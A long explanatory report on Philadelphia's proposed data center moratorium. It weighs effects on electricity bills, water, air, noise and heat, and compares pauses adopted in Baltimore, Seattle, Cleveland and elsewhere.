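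Council has other ways to help people with their bills. Jamie Van Nostrand, an energy policy expert at the University of Pennsylvania, told Council members that bills were rising because of forces "largely outside of the City's control." He recommended that the city promote energy efficiency and take part in utility rate cases before the Public Utility Commission. The city could use those cases to argue that PECO should put data centers in a separate class, as PPL agreed to do. Unlike a moratorium, a separate class would also protect Philadelphians from the delivery costs of data centers in Bucks County.

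## Effects on water, air, noise and heat

A data center turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and removing that heat causes many of its effects on neighbors. These effects are more local than the effect on electricity bills, so a pause in Philadelphia would do more to prevent them. But most of them depend on where a developer puts the equipment and what kind it buys, which the city could regulate. The main exception is a large gas-fired power plant on the site, which would pollute the air all year even with good pollution controls.

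A developer can't minimize every harm at once. Cooling with air uses less water than cooling with water, but it uses more electricity and usually needs more fans, which make noise and blow hot air toward the neighbors. If City Council limited only water use, the noise and heat could get worse.

### Water

In an evaporative system, some of the water turns to vapor in cooling towers and carries heat away. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so operators drain part of it and add fresh water. A dry system blows outdoor air across coils, like a car radiator, and uses almost no water.

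Developers often promise "closed-loop" cooling, which can still consume water. The loop of liquid that circulates past the servers rarely needs refilling, but if it passes its heat to a cooling tower, the tower consumes water. The *Data Center Ordinance Guide* (2026), which the Chester County and Montgomery County Planning Commissions wrote for suburban municipalities, recommends requiring a closed loop for the computing equipment. A developer could arguably comply and still evaporate millions of gallons a day, so a limit in gallons would be safer.

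Evaporating one gallon of water removes a little over 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data center's size gives a rough maximum for its water use. The table assumes that the building runs at full power, that all its heat leaves by evaporation, and that operators drain one gallon for every three that evaporate. It compares the resulting water use with the roughly 230 million gallons a day that the Philadelphia Water Department supplies.

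| Power use | Water needed per day | Share of the city's supply |
|---|---|---|
| 140 MW | 1.7 million gallons | 0.8% |
| 300 MW | 3.7 million gallons | 1.6% |
| 500 MW | 6.2 million gallons | 2.7% |

Actual use would usually be lower, because data centers seldom run at full power and evaporate less water in cold weather. The city's treatment plants can produce more than twice as much water as customers now use. One data center is therefore unlikely to cause a water shortage in Philadelphia, though the pipes and sewers near the site might need work.

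The campaign's figure of five million gallons a day is plausible for a very large evaporative cooling system. WHYY's *Conshohocken-area residents push back against proposed data center* gives the same maximum and reports that data centers have drained residents' wells in some places. Drained wells are not a realistic danger in Philadelphia, which takes its drinking water from two large rivers.

Other data centers use far less. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a Wisconsin news report that Microsoft data centers there would use up to 8.4 million gallons a year. That averages about 23,000 gallons a day, less than 1% of the campaign's maximum. The suburban guide mentions millions of gallons a day in one chapter and millions a year in another, so anyone quoting a figure should check whether it is daily or yearly and which cooling system it applies to.

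City planners told the Planning Commission that data centers are among the country's ten largest water-consuming industries, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. That national ranking is little help in estimating how much water one building would use.

A moratorium in Philadelphia wouldn't protect all of the city's water. Brian O'Neill's proposed data center in Plymouth Township, near Conshohocken, would use well water that comes from the Schuylkill River, upstream of two of the city's three treatment plants. O'Neill says the operators would recycle it. Even five million gallons a day would be a small part of the river's usual flow, but it would matter more in a drought, especially if several projects drew from the river.

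Council could set a daily limit and require developers to show that the pipes and sewers have enough capacity. It could also require a drought plan, as the suburban guide recommends. Data centers could use treated wastewater, but PSR Pennsylvania says less than 5% of their water comes from alternative sources, partly because lower-quality water can shorten the life of equipment.

### Backup generators

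Most backup generators at data centers burn diesel. Their exhaust contains nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form ozone in sunlight, and soot, which can reach deep into the lungs. Both can make asthma worse.

Emissions depend heavily on the type of engine. The federal government groups diesel engines into tiers by how much they pollute. Emergency generators can be Tier 2, but the suburban guide recommends Tier 4, the cleanest. For the largest generators, Tier 2 allows roughly 6 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour and Tier 4 allows 0.67. The table shows the emissions at those rates if generators powered the whole data center.

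| Data center and engines | NOx per hour | NOx in 100 hours | NOx in 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 MW, Tier 2 | 0.9 tons | 93 tons | 463 tons |
| 140 MW, Tier 4 | 0.1 tons | 10 tons | 52 tons |
| 500 MW, Tier 2 | 3.3 tons | 331 tons | 1,650 tons |
| 500 MW, Tier 4 | 0.4 tons | 37 tons | 185 tons |

Most generators run far less than 500 hours a year. Operators test them regularly, but usually for a short time and often below full power, so routine testing would emit much less than these totals. But the catalysts in Tier 4 engines need time to warm up, so they are less effective in short tests.

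Spotlight PA (2025) reported that many data centers were running their backup generators more often, worsening air quality and prompting complaints about noise. Federal rules don't limit how long generators can run in a true emergency, according to Virginia's environmental agency (Virginia DEQ, 2025). Virginia caps their total use at 500 hours a year.

Governor Shapiro's proposal to cut power first to data centers that lack new supply of their own could increase air pollution during a grid emergency. It would protect households from blackouts, but the data centers would probably switch to their generators, often on hot days when ozone is already high. Tier 2 diesel generators running for six hours at a 500-megawatt site would emit about 20 tons of NOx. The suburban guide encourages large batteries, which could cover a short outage without exhaust.

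### Gas turbines on the site

Gas turbines emit less soot than diesel engines and much less NOx per kilowatt-hour, but a plant that supplied a data center's everyday power would run all year. A modern gas plant with catalytic controls emits around 0.05 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour, so one producing 500 megawatts continuously would emit about 110 tons a year. Simpler turbines without those controls could emit many times more.

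Gas plants also emit carbon monoxide, fine particles and formaldehyde. The suburban planners warn that turbines can worsen air quality for miles even when they comply with their permits. They recommend that zoning codes treat an on-site power plant as a separate use, so that approving a data center doesn't automatically approve the plant. In Philadelphia this would help only if Council also changed I-3 zoning, which already allows power plants by right.

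### The city's air rules

Marilyn Howarth, a physician, told Perrin that the city's air rules would be a significant obstacle to any data center. She is probably right about a data center with its own gas plant on site. One that took its power from the grid could likely comply, but it might have to buy cleaner generators and accept limits on their use.

One obstacle is the state's rule for "major" sources of NOx. The Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *Definitions* (2022) sets the threshold at 25 tons a year in Philadelphia and the four suburban counties around it, compared with 100 in most of the state. The threshold applies to what a facility could emit under its permit, even if it expects to emit less. A new major source generally has to install the most effective controls available and pay for reductions elsewhere. At the strictest ratio in the state's table, it would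 have to offset each ton of NOx with 1.3 tons of reductions.

The 25-ton threshold dates from an older federal ozone standard. A federal court decision prevented Pennsylvania from dropping the threshold when the standard changed (Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection, 2007).

By the estimates above, a 140-megawatt data center with Tier 4 generators could stay under 25 tons if its permit limited the generators to 100 hours a year. With the same limit, a 500-megawatt one would emit 37 tons and need 48 tons of offsets, unless it accepted a limit of about 65 hours or replaced some generators with batteries. The gas plant would emit more than four times the 25-ton threshold.

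The 25-ton threshold would also apply to developers who moved to Upper Merion or Bucks County, but Philadelphia has additional rules. Philadelphia Air Management Services' *Installation Permit Application for Internal Combustion Engines* (2025) uses 500 hours a year as an emergency engine's maximum running time unless the applicant proposes another limit. The form covers engines that emit less than 6.6 tons of NOx in 12 months. A three-megawatt Tier 2 generator would emit about 10 tons in 500 hours but 2 tons in 100, so its owner would have a good reason to accept a 100-hour limit. A 500-megawatt data center would need at least 167 generators of that size.

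New facilities may also need a health assessment. The Philadelphia Air Pollution Control Board's *Air Management Regulation VI* (2023), which took effect in January 2024, controls toxic air pollutants. Wiener (2022) described the proposal for Air Management Services in *Proposed AMR VI Amendments and Air Toxics Health Risk Assessment*. The proposal expanded the list of pollutants from 99 to 217 and required a risk analysis for new permits above certain emission levels. The city would treat an added cancer risk of up to one in a million as negligible and decide case by case on risks between that and 100 in a million.

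The environmental consultancy ALL4 notes that the city's list includes diesel soot, which New Jersey's similar program leaves out. This could matter a great deal for a site with more than a hundred diesel engines. California estimates that lifelong exposure to one microgram of diesel soot per cubic meter of air adds a cancer risk of about 300 in a million. On that estimate, a long-term average of 0.003 micrograms would reach the city's one-in-a-million level. The form gives a 100-hour limit as one way for an engine's owner to avoid the full assessment. If the city let each engine qualify separately, it could underestimate their combined effect.

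The city also restricts when owners may test generators. The Philadelphia Air Pollution Control Board's *Air Management Regulation XV* (2009) bans most testing on days with poor air quality from May through September. On other days in those months, owners can test only from 5 p.m. to 11 p.m., or until 7:30 a.m. if they can show that they comply with the noise code. Evening testing helps limit ozone, which needs sunlight to form, but most people are home then. The suburban guide, which focuses more on noise, recommends testing only from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays. Philadelphia would have to change its regulation to adopt those hours from May through September.

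### Air near the old refinery

Drexel researchers found disproportionate asthma, cancer and heart disease near the refinery, which is a reason for caution about any new pollution there. People with asthma are more sensitive to NOx, ozone and soot. But the research can't show how much illness a data center would add, which would depend on its emissions, the height of its exhaust stacks, the wind and the distance to homes.

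The refinery also emitted different pollutants than a data center would. Around the time it closed, benzene levels at its fence averaged several times the federal action level of nine micrograms per cubic meter. The main health risk from benzene is cancer, and a data center on grid power would emit very little of it.

WHYY's *Philadelphia changed how it regulates toxic air pollution* cites a 2019 federal estimate, made before the refinery closed, that toxic air pollution gave residents a lifetime cancer risk of 30 in a million. This would mean about 47 cases citywide if exposure stayed the same. The estimate isn't a good baseline for judging generators because it leaves out cancer from diesel soot, for which the US Environmental Protection Agency has no risk factor.

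What HRP might build instead of a data center also matters. Critics of its warehouses told Perrin they worried about heavy truck traffic. A data center that used grid power and rarely ran its generators could produce less diesel exhaust on an ordinary day than a group of busy warehouses. It would almost certainly produce more on a day when all its generators ran.

### Noise

Cooling fans, chillers, pumps and electrical transformers run day and night. Generators are louder but run only during tests and outages. The suburban planners say much of this equipment makes a steady rushing sound, while some fans, compressors and generators also produce a low hum that travels farther and passes through walls more easily.

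Noise meters usually report A-weighted decibels (dBA), which give less weight to low-pitched sounds because people hear them less well. A low hum can therefore bother someone at home even when the dBA reading looks acceptable. C-weighted decibels (dBC) capture more of the hum, so a large gap between the two readings suggests a low-frequency problem.

An increase of 10 decibels sounds about twice as loud, and ten identical machines together are 10 decibels louder than one. A site with many quiet machines could therefore still be noisy. Sound from a small source falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles. If cooling equipment measured 60 dBA at 250 feet, it would measure about 48 dBA at 1,000 feet and 42 dBA at 2,000 feet. Sound from a long row of fans fades more slowly at first, but walls and other buildings can block some of it.

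Published complaints are easier to find than careful measurements. The Tribune Chronicle's *As summer temperatures rise, data center debate heats up* (2026) described an 82-year-old woman in Lowell, Massachusetts, who wouldn't fill her pool because of the air conditioners and diesel generators at the data center behind her house. Her neighborhood is a better comparison for Grays Ferry than a rural site, but her account doesn't show how loud the equipment was. PSR Pennsylvania says people near data centers report headaches, stress and sleep disturbance. It also warns of noise that could damage hearing after half an hour, but that affects workers inside, not neighbors.

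Philadelphia's noise code generally limits sound from a business to five decibels above the background level at the nearest occupied home. This limit is hard to apply to a data center that runs constantly, because inspectors can't easily measure the background without its hum. The hum may come to count as part of the background, and a second building that opened later might then be allowed another five decibels.

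A noise study before construction would solve much of this problem. The suburban guide recommends one, and another after the building opens. It also recommends a nighttime limit of 40 dBA and 50 dBC at the property line. If an area is already louder than that, as South Philadelphia may well be near the expressway, the data center couldn't add to the existing level. These limits are much stricter than Philadelphia's current rule, and they cover low-frequency noise.

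A developer could meet a strict noise limit by using slower fans, adding sound barriers, putting equipment indoors or building farther from homes. The guide recommends keeping data centers 1,000 feet from homes, or at least 500 feet if they perform unusually well. A 40-acre square is about 1,320 feet on each side, so a large building there couldn't have a 1,000-foot buffer within its own lot. The Bellwether District covers about two square miles, which gives HRP room to put a data center well away from homes, with warehouses in between.

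### Where "5 or 15 degrees" comes from

Hannah Sassaman gave 6abc this range of 5 to 15 degrees for "ambient temperature," which normally means air temperature. The probable source is *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026), which estimated that the land surface around data centers warmed by an average of 2°C (3.6°F) after the centers opened. The maximum was 9.1°C (about 16°F), according to Slashdot's *AI Data Centers Can Warm Surrounding Areas By Up To 9.1C*. In Fahrenheit, Sassaman's 15 degrees is therefore close to the study's maximum, and her 5 is higher than its average.

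Her claim is about air temperature, but the study used satellite readings of ground and rooftop temperatures from 2004 to 2024. On a sunny day, a dark roof or parking lot can be far hotter than the air above it, so a change in surface temperature doesn't mean an equal change in air temperature.

It is also doubtful that the servers caused the warming. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, notes that most of the sites used only 10 to 20 megawatts and that their concrete roofs and parking lots could explain the warming. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which sells services to the data center industry, but a simple calculation supports his argument. IO+'s *AI data centers as a source of local warming* reports that the warming clearly weakened only beyond about seven kilometers. Spread over a circle of that radius, 20 megawatts is about 0.13 watts per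 square meter, while sunlight averages well over 100. Chris Preist, a University of Bristol researcher, also asked how much of the warming came from the buildings rather than the computing.

The researchers left out sites in or near densely populated areas to avoid other sources of heat, IO+ reports. This makes the results harder to apply to Philadelphia. A large building changes the surface much more when it replaces a field than when it goes on an old refinery site, where HRP already plans warehouses and asphalt.

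Better evidence comes from Phoenix, where David Sailor and two colleagues at Arizona State University drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centers between June and October 2025 (ASU News, *Turning down the heat from data centers*, 2026). They measured air temperature upwind and downwind at the same time, which helps separate a data center's heat from the weather. The sites used between 36 and 169 megawatts and cooled their equipment mostly with air.

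Air downwind of the data centers was 1.3°F to 1.6°F warmer on average and at most 4°F warmer. The researchers could detect the difference up to a third of a mile away. Four sites in a desert city are a small sample, and other buildings or roads downwind could have contributed. Sailor expects to find larger effects in other weather. A 500-megawatt campus would release about three times as much heat as the largest site he studied, so it could have a larger effect, but these measurements don't support a figure of 15 degrees.

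A degree or two would still matter in South Philadelphia, already one of the city's hottest areas. A federal mapping project found temperature differences of around 10 degrees across the city, according to WHYY's *Some Philly neighborhoods can be up to 12 degrees hotter*. Extra heat would be most dangerous for people without air conditioning, and people who have it would run it more.

A developer could point the exhaust away from homes, plant trees, leave a wider buffer or use some evaporative cooling on the hottest days. It could also sell the waste heat, though Philadelphia's district heating network carries steam, which is much hotter than the water that leaves a data center. The suburban guide calls for developers to submit a plan to reduce heat but sets no limit in degrees. With so few measurements, a minimum distance from homes is probably easier to enforce than such a limit.

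### Which harms rules could control

| Harm | What a rule could limit | What Philadelphia has now |
|---|---|---|
| Water use | Gallons per day | No limit written for data centers |
| Generator exhaust | Engine type, number and running hours | Permits, health assessments and limits on testing |
| Gas plant exhaust | Size, controls or whether to allow one | Air permits, but zoning that allows power plants |
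| Noise | dBA and dBC at the nearest home | A limit based on background noise |
| Heat | Distance from homes and direction of exhaust | No limit written for data centers |

Water use and noise depend most on design, and the city could set numerical limits on both that inspectors can check. Much the same is true of generator exhaust, as long as officials consider the combined emissions of all the engines. Heat depends more on the site, because distance may protect neighbors more than equipment does. A gas plant is the hardest to make acceptable through design, so Council may have to decide whether to allow one at all.

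Some of these rules are less urgent than the coalition suggests. An early application could protect a developer from later zoning changes, but it generally doesn't exempt a business from later rules on how it operates. Council could probably tighten noise limits or restrict generator testing after a data center opened. But a finished building couldn't be moved farther from homes, and replacing its cooling system would be very expensive. Council therefore needs to set rules on location, size, cooling and on-site power before a developer applies, whether or not it passes a moratorium.

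## What moratoria elsewhere have done

Most places that have paused data centers are still working on permanent rules, and several have extended their pauses to finish them. This supports the Philadelphia coalition's view that a few months would be too short. But all the pauses described here were initially for 18 months or less. Seattle's pause also didn't stop two large projects, because their developers had applied before it began.

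### Six pauses compared

| Place | Length | What it covers | What prompted it | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | One year | Data centers of 10 MW or more | A suspected project at Baltimore Peninsula | Study due by March 2027; dispute over a bill to set rules |
| Seattle | One year, plus up to six months | Data centers over 20 MVA; existing ones may expand | Five proposals totaling 369 MW | Two earlier applications can go ahead |
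| Cleveland | Three months, plus up to three | Standalone data centers and their expansions | A 150 MW proposal | Rules late; council prepared to extend |
| New Orleans | One year, extendable | All data centers | A proposal in New Orleans East | Unclear whether permanent rules have passed |
| Nashville | Temporary | Zoning, building and grading permits | Unclear | Bill passed its first vote in June; final result unclear |
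| New York State | One year | New data centers | Dozens of proposals | Legislature passed the bill in June |

For a data center, a megavolt-ampere (MVA) is roughly the same as a megawatt. The unnamed customer in Philadelphia has asked PECO for 500 megawatts, more than all five Seattle proposals combined and over three times the Cleveland project. No developer appears to have sued over any of the six pauses, although most are less than a year old.

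### Baltimore

Baltimore's council acted on evidence much like Philadelphia's. CBS News' *Baltimore moves closer to pausing data center construction in the city* reported calls to investigate a transmission line project at Baltimore Peninsula, a South Baltimore redevelopment area where council members believed a company would build a data center. Exelon owns both the local utility, BGE, and PECO. Philadelphia's council could likewise treat PECO's plans for the Bellwether substation as reason enough to act.

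However, the pause may not be what stopped that project. The Banner, a Baltimore news site, reported that a state law called the Utility RELIEF Act had already blocked it.

Baltimore's city council passed its moratorium on May 11, 2026, and ordered a nine-month study of data centers' effects on the power grid, bills, the economy and health (Baltimore Fishbowl, 2026). Two days later, the NAACP (2026) praised Mayor Brandon Scott for approving it. A council committee had agreed to delay the start by 30 days, according to Govly's *City Council Hearing* (2026), so the pause should end around June 2027. If the study arrives in March, the council will have about three months to pass laws based on it.

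Councilmember Phylicia Porter didn't want to wait for the study. Her bill would require every data center project to get a health equity assessment, public input and a council vote. She argued that a moratorium "is not public policy" and would leave residents unprotected if the federal government challenged it, according to WMAR's *Debate over data centers returns to Baltimore City as neighbors oppose legislation*. Dozens of residents came to the Planning Commission in August, many to oppose her bill, and the commission declined to support it.

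Some opponents thought the bill was premature, while others opposed any rules because they wanted a permanent ban. Alvarez (2026), in *Baltimore residents fight City Council over controversial data center bill*, quoted one opponent who compared the bill to preparing the city for "the right vampires" instead of keeping vampires out.

The Philadelphia coalition could easily split in the same way once it has to decide, in response to a specific bill, whether any large data center is acceptable. A moratorium may not end the argument, which in Baltimore resumed within three months.

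### Seattle

In April 2026, Seattle's electric utility told city officials that four companies had approached it about five data centers. Together, the data centers would use up to 369 megawatts, enough to power about 300,000 homes, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. In June, the council unanimously passed an emergency moratorium that took effect immediately, and directed city departments to study data centers' effects on the grid, water, rates, jobs and health.

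Seattle adopted its moratorium two months after the first reports, which is fast for a city government, but two developers had already applied to build data centers. Digital Realty had proposed a six-story one downtown, and another developer had proposed a nine-story one in the SODO district, south of downtown. Krieg (2026) reported in *Seattle’s Historic Moratorium Didn’t Stop This Data Center* that both can go ahead under the old rules. Together they would add nearly 100 megawatts at peak times to a city that now uses up to 2,000.

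Opponents asked the city in October to require more environmental review of the downtown project. A review might slow the project or reduce its effects, but the moratorium can't stop it.

Seattle's experience is the best outside evidence for the coalition's argument about timing. Its council was ready to pass a ban, as Philadelphia's is not, and developers still acted before it could. It also shows a risk in campaigning loudly for a pause, because every month of public debate warns developers and gives them a reason to apply. Philadelphia's Council could reduce that risk by quickly advertising a hearing on a specific bill.

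At a July hearing, Seattle residents urged the council to keep the restrictions or go further. The city was considering whether to renew the moratorium, adopt permanent rules or ban new AI data centers, according to KIRO 7's *‘Ban data centers entirely’* (2026).

### Cleveland's short deadline

Cleveland officials acted after a proposal for a 150-megawatt data center in Slavic Village, a neighborhood southeast of downtown, seemed to catch them by surprise. The mayor's administration denied the project a permit for the time being. The original bill would have paused data centers until May 2027, but a council committee cut the pause to three months, Signal Cleveland reported. Councilmember Tanmay Shah argued unsuccessfully for a six-month pause.

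The committee chairman, Brian Kazy, expected draft rules by September 14. A working group was to advise on them, and he hoped it would include both strong supporters and strong opponents of data centers. The pause ends on October 16 and can be extended once, by up to three months, according to the City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026).

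Cleveland's schedule was too optimistic. On October 12, *Cleveland readies to extend pause on new data centers* (Castele, 2026) reported that a council member said the city needed another 90 days to write the rules. Two days later, the council was preparing to extend the pause into early 2027 (Oprea, 2026, *Cleveland City Council Set to Extend Data Center Moratorium to Early 2027*).

Shah was right about the time, but the short deadline was still useful because everyone could see within three months that the rules were late, and council members had to ask for more time in public. Under a three-year moratorium, Philadelphia's Council could do nothing for two years without missing a deadline.

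Philadelphia would need a longer schedule than Cleveland's, because Mayor Parker's task force doesn't report until June 30, 2027. An 18-month pause starting in January 2027 would end a year after that report and six months after the next Council takes office. Council could set deadlines for introducing a bill and holding a hearing, and allow one extension if members met them.

The coalition could fairly object that each renewal would require another campaign, and that a developer could apply if Council let the pause lapse even briefly. These are reasons to write the extension into the original ordinance, as Cleveland and Seattle did.

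### New Orleans, Nashville and New York

In January 2026, the New Orleans City Council told the City Planning Commission to study a one-year interim zoning district, a temporary classification that would stop licenses and approvals for data centers across the city. According to the New Orleans City Council (2026), the motions themselves put a hold on data centers while the commission held hearings. The council separately asked planners to define data centers, decide where they could go and consider standards for noise and safety.

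In Nashville, the Metro Council voted 26 to 1 on June 9 to advance a moratorium on accepting or approving data center permits, and scheduled a public hearing for July 7, according to The Pamphleteer's *BL2026-1448* (2026). This was the first of three votes a bill needs there.

New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on June 4 and left the decision to Governor Kathy Hochul, Food & Water Watch reported. Activists at Philadelphia's planning meeting in July described New York's pause as already adopted, but it is unclear whether Hochul signed the bill as written. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium earlier in the year, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

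A developer can avoid a city moratorium by moving to the next town, but a state moratorium prevents this. A Pennsylvania bill would have imposed a three-year statewide moratorium, but it expired with the legislative session in November.

### How unusual three years is

The campaign's proposed three-year moratorium would be twice as long as the longest initial term among these examples. Montgomery County, Maryland, adopted an 18-month pause in the summer of 2026 (S&P Global, 2026). Anne Arundel County, south of Baltimore, chose a 15-month moratorium over an outright ban (Gellman, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*, September 2026). In Memphis, a one-year moratorium failed to pass, and the council chose a shorter ban (CBS News, *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium*).

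Extensions have brought some shorter moratoria closer to the three years the Philadelphia campaign demands. Baltimore County adopted its first pause in February 2026 and extended it by a year in September, according to *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County* (Bansil, 2026). The new end date is December 2027, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County to vote on extending data center moratorium until December 2027*, so the pause will last about 22 months. *Lexington's data center moratorium extended through Oct. 2027* (LEX 18, 2026) reports that Lexington, Kentucky, voted 11 to 0 to extend its pause through October 2027.

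Charlotte, North Carolina, extended its pause through the same month (Alex, *Charlotte Extends Data Center Moratorium Until 2027*, 2026). Council members said they were waiting for several things, mainly state action, before making permanent decisions (WSOC-TV, *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments*, 2026). Philadelphia could face the same delay if Council waited for Harrisburg or federal regulators to settle who pays for the grid.

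Sundberg (2026) reported on December 4, in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*, that a coalition of environmental and economic justice groups in Washington State also wants a three-year statewide moratorium. Governor Bob Ferguson prefers rules and promised the most comprehensive ones in the country, much as Governor Shapiro has in Pennsylvania. But relying on rules alone leaves a state with no protection if they don't pass, and a similar Washington bill failed in the state senate earlier in the year after heavy lobbying by Amazon and Microsoft.

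A proposed moratorium can be followed by a permanent ban. Harford County, northeast of Baltimore, considered a 90-day moratorium after residents learned that a golf course could become a data center campus, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026). Bansil (2026) reported in *How 2 political outsiders led the push* that by September it was the only county in Maryland with a permanent ban. This gives developers some reason to suspect that people who ask for time to study data centers actually want to ban them.

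The Minneapolis City Council narrowly voted in November to require its own approval for each new data center, a compromise that was the second choice of people who wanted a ban, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026). This is close to what Sonya Sanders asked for at the Philadelphia rally, since elected officials would have to approve each project in public. It is unclear whether Pennsylvania courts would let a council refuse a project that met every written standard.

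### Writing a definition that leaves out hospitals and universities

Baltimore's bill defined a data center as a facility for remote storage, processing and distribution of data that can use at least 10 megawatts. The city's development agency wanted to raise the threshold to 25 megawatts, which the state uses, because it feared that the ban could "unintentionally" cover unrelated projects with large power needs. Council President Zeke Cohen replied that an amendment already made clear that the ban applied only to data centers, according to WCBM's *Baltimore City Council considers data center moratorium*.

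Hospitals are the clearest example of the agency's concern. A large medical campus can use many megawatts for lighting, heating, cooling and equipment, while its servers use only a small share. If an ordinance doesn't specify whether its power threshold applies to the whole campus or just the computing, a hospital can't be sure whether it exceeds the threshold. According to Govly's summary, the committee discussed excluding hospitals and research institutions by name.

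While the council debated the pause, Johns Hopkins University was planning a 25,000-square-foot computing center for research in medicine, public health, engineering and astronomy. According to the Miami Herald's *Johns Hopkins advances $192M data center as Baltimore debates moratorium*, the state approved about $9 million toward a $192 million expansion of the university's computing. Hopkins said the building would use less than 10 megawatts, which put it outside the ban, but its spokesperson couldn't give The Banner an exact figure.

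Exempting universities can also be controversial. Some Hopkins neighbors oppose its separate Data Science and AI Institute, which the university says is not a data center and should use no more electricity than a typical academic building. According to Baltimore Brew (2026), a nonprofit that gives those neighbors legal support wanted the council to introduce its own zoning bill immediately. Philadelphia has several large universities and hospitals, so it would probably face complaints from institutions that want certainty and from neighbors who don't trust them.

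Cleveland's pause instead depends on a property's "principal use." It covers standalone data centers, including hyperscale ones owned by the companies that use them, but not computing facilities on property used mainly for something else. A hospital's server room is therefore exempt at any size.

Montgomery County's definition covers projects built in stages better than Shapiro's executive order does. Both set the threshold at 25 megawatts, but the county's applies to the combined demand of a facility "or group of facilities," so a developer can't avoid it by splitting a campus into 20-megawatt buildings, as the order would allow.

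A Philadelphia ordinance could combine these two approaches by covering properties whose main use is computing and whose buildings together need at least 25 megawatts. That would include PECO's 500-megawatt customer and probably exclude every data center now operating in the city. It would also exclude most hospital and university computing without naming any institution.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

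The latest national count, *Q1 2026* (2026) by the research firm Data Center Watch, covers only January through March 2026. It found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that the firm's count of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in those three months.

| Period | Value of projects blocked or delayed | Opposition groups |
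|---|---|---|
| Two years covered by the firm's first report | $64 billion | 142 in 24 states |
| 2025 | At least $156 billion | 396 in 42 states |
| January to March 2026 | About $130 billion | 833 in 49 states |

These totals include delayed projects, which may still open, so they are larger than the value of the projects opponents have stopped. The firm's first report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones, so 28% of the total was blocked. If the same share held in early 2026, the blocked projects would be worth about $36 billion.

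Even that could be too high. Before construction, a data center project's value is its developer's cost estimate, which often includes later phases that may never be built. Some blocked projects would have failed anyway for lack of a customer or power, and others may have moved to another town. Developers can also challenge a rejection in court, as Brian O'Neill has done in Upper Merion.

The total in Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* also omits projects whose developers never publicly disclosed their value. If a Philadelphia moratorium caused PECO's unnamed customer to give up before announcing anything, the loss might never appear in a national total.

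It is also hard to tell how much of the disruption moratoria caused. The 2025 update attributes it to a mix of organized opposition, moratoria and lawsuits. Residents can defeat a project at a zoning hearing without a moratorium. A moratorium can also keep developers from applying at all, and those projects would never be counted.

### What voters and surveys say

CNBC counted 41 measures on local ballots in ten states on November 3, 2026, that would restrict data centers in various ways. Political Wire reported that voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them. Capital B, a news organization that covers Black communities, identified Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win.

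In one of the votes, a city in Trumbull County, Ohio, considered a ban. The next day, the council in nearby Niles extended its own pause on permits, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Niles passes data center moratorium extension* (2026).

These results should worry any politician who wants to defend a data center in a local election. They are weaker evidence of what the average American town wants, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where opponents have organized or officials expect a fight. Philadelphia has not held such a vote.

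The Annenberg Policy Center's survey is a better guide to national opinion. Of the 1,320 adult US citizens surveyed between June 16 and July 19, 2026, 61% opposed building new data centers. WHYY reported that 49% had given that answer to the same question in February and March. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error a little under three percentage points, so a 12-point rise is too large to be chance.

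Views of AI itself hardly changed in those months. In the summer survey, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect and 18% a positive one. People therefore seem to have turned against data centers for other reasons. Matt Levendusky, a Penn professor involved in the survey, suggested press coverage and rising electricity bills.

Levendusky also said that he found opposition among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and that people living near proposed sites were no more opposed than people living far away. The finding about distance weakens the charge that opponents only object to data centers in their own neighborhood. But his remark that few people besides AI companies advocate for data centers is harder to accept, because construction workers filled the room at Cleveland's moratorium hearing.

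Some people evidently oppose data centers but don't want a blanket halt. Food & Water Watch cites polling by Heatmap, a climate news site, in which 70% opposed a data center near their homes and 61% supported a nationwide pause. Neither poll measured support for a three-year moratorium or opinion in Philadelphia.

### Whether a pause only moves the project

Opponents of moratoria mostly warn about lost investment. In Baltimore County, the Maryland Tech Council, trade groups and labor unions asked for a shorter pause, saying a long one could drive away jobs and tax revenue, The Banner reported. One developer's lawyer said his client was close to an agreement with a data center operator. The county council voted 5 to 2 against an amendment to end the pause on August 30, and then extended the pause. In Cleveland, Council President Blaine Griffin wanted environmental protections but also worried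 about signaling that the city was "closed for business."

Another objection is that a moratorium will send projects to places with weaker rules. A company that needs computing power soon can build in the next county, where the electric grid may be the same but the officials less demanding. The country would then have just as many data centers, and some would pollute more than they would have under a strict city's supervision.

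This is plausible, but none of the six pauses compared above clearly caused a project to move. Companies can't move just anywhere, since they need land, fiber-optic lines and a very large power connection. A developer who has spent a year negotiating with a utility might prefer to wait out a short pause. A three-year wait would make moving much more attractive, so the objection is stronger against Philadelphia's proposal than against Cleveland's.

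Neighboring governments can also block projects that a moratorium displaces. A developer turned away from Baltimore in late 2026 would find pauses in Baltimore, Anne Arundel and Montgomery counties and a ban in Harford. Some of those councils may have acted partly because they feared receiving their neighbors' projects. Philadelphia's suburbs can't easily do the same, because Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has ruled that townships lack the power to impose a moratorium. A pause in Philadelphia is therefore more likely than one in Baltimore to push a project into the suburbs.

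How bad it would be for a moratorium to push a data center out of Philadelphia depends on which harm matters most. Residents of Grays Ferry would avoid the noise and exhaust. If the new site were farther from homes, fewer people overall might breathe the exhaust, even if the generators were dirtier than Philadelphia's air rules allow. But people near the new site would have the data center instead, and PECO's customers in the city could still pay part of the cost of connecting it.
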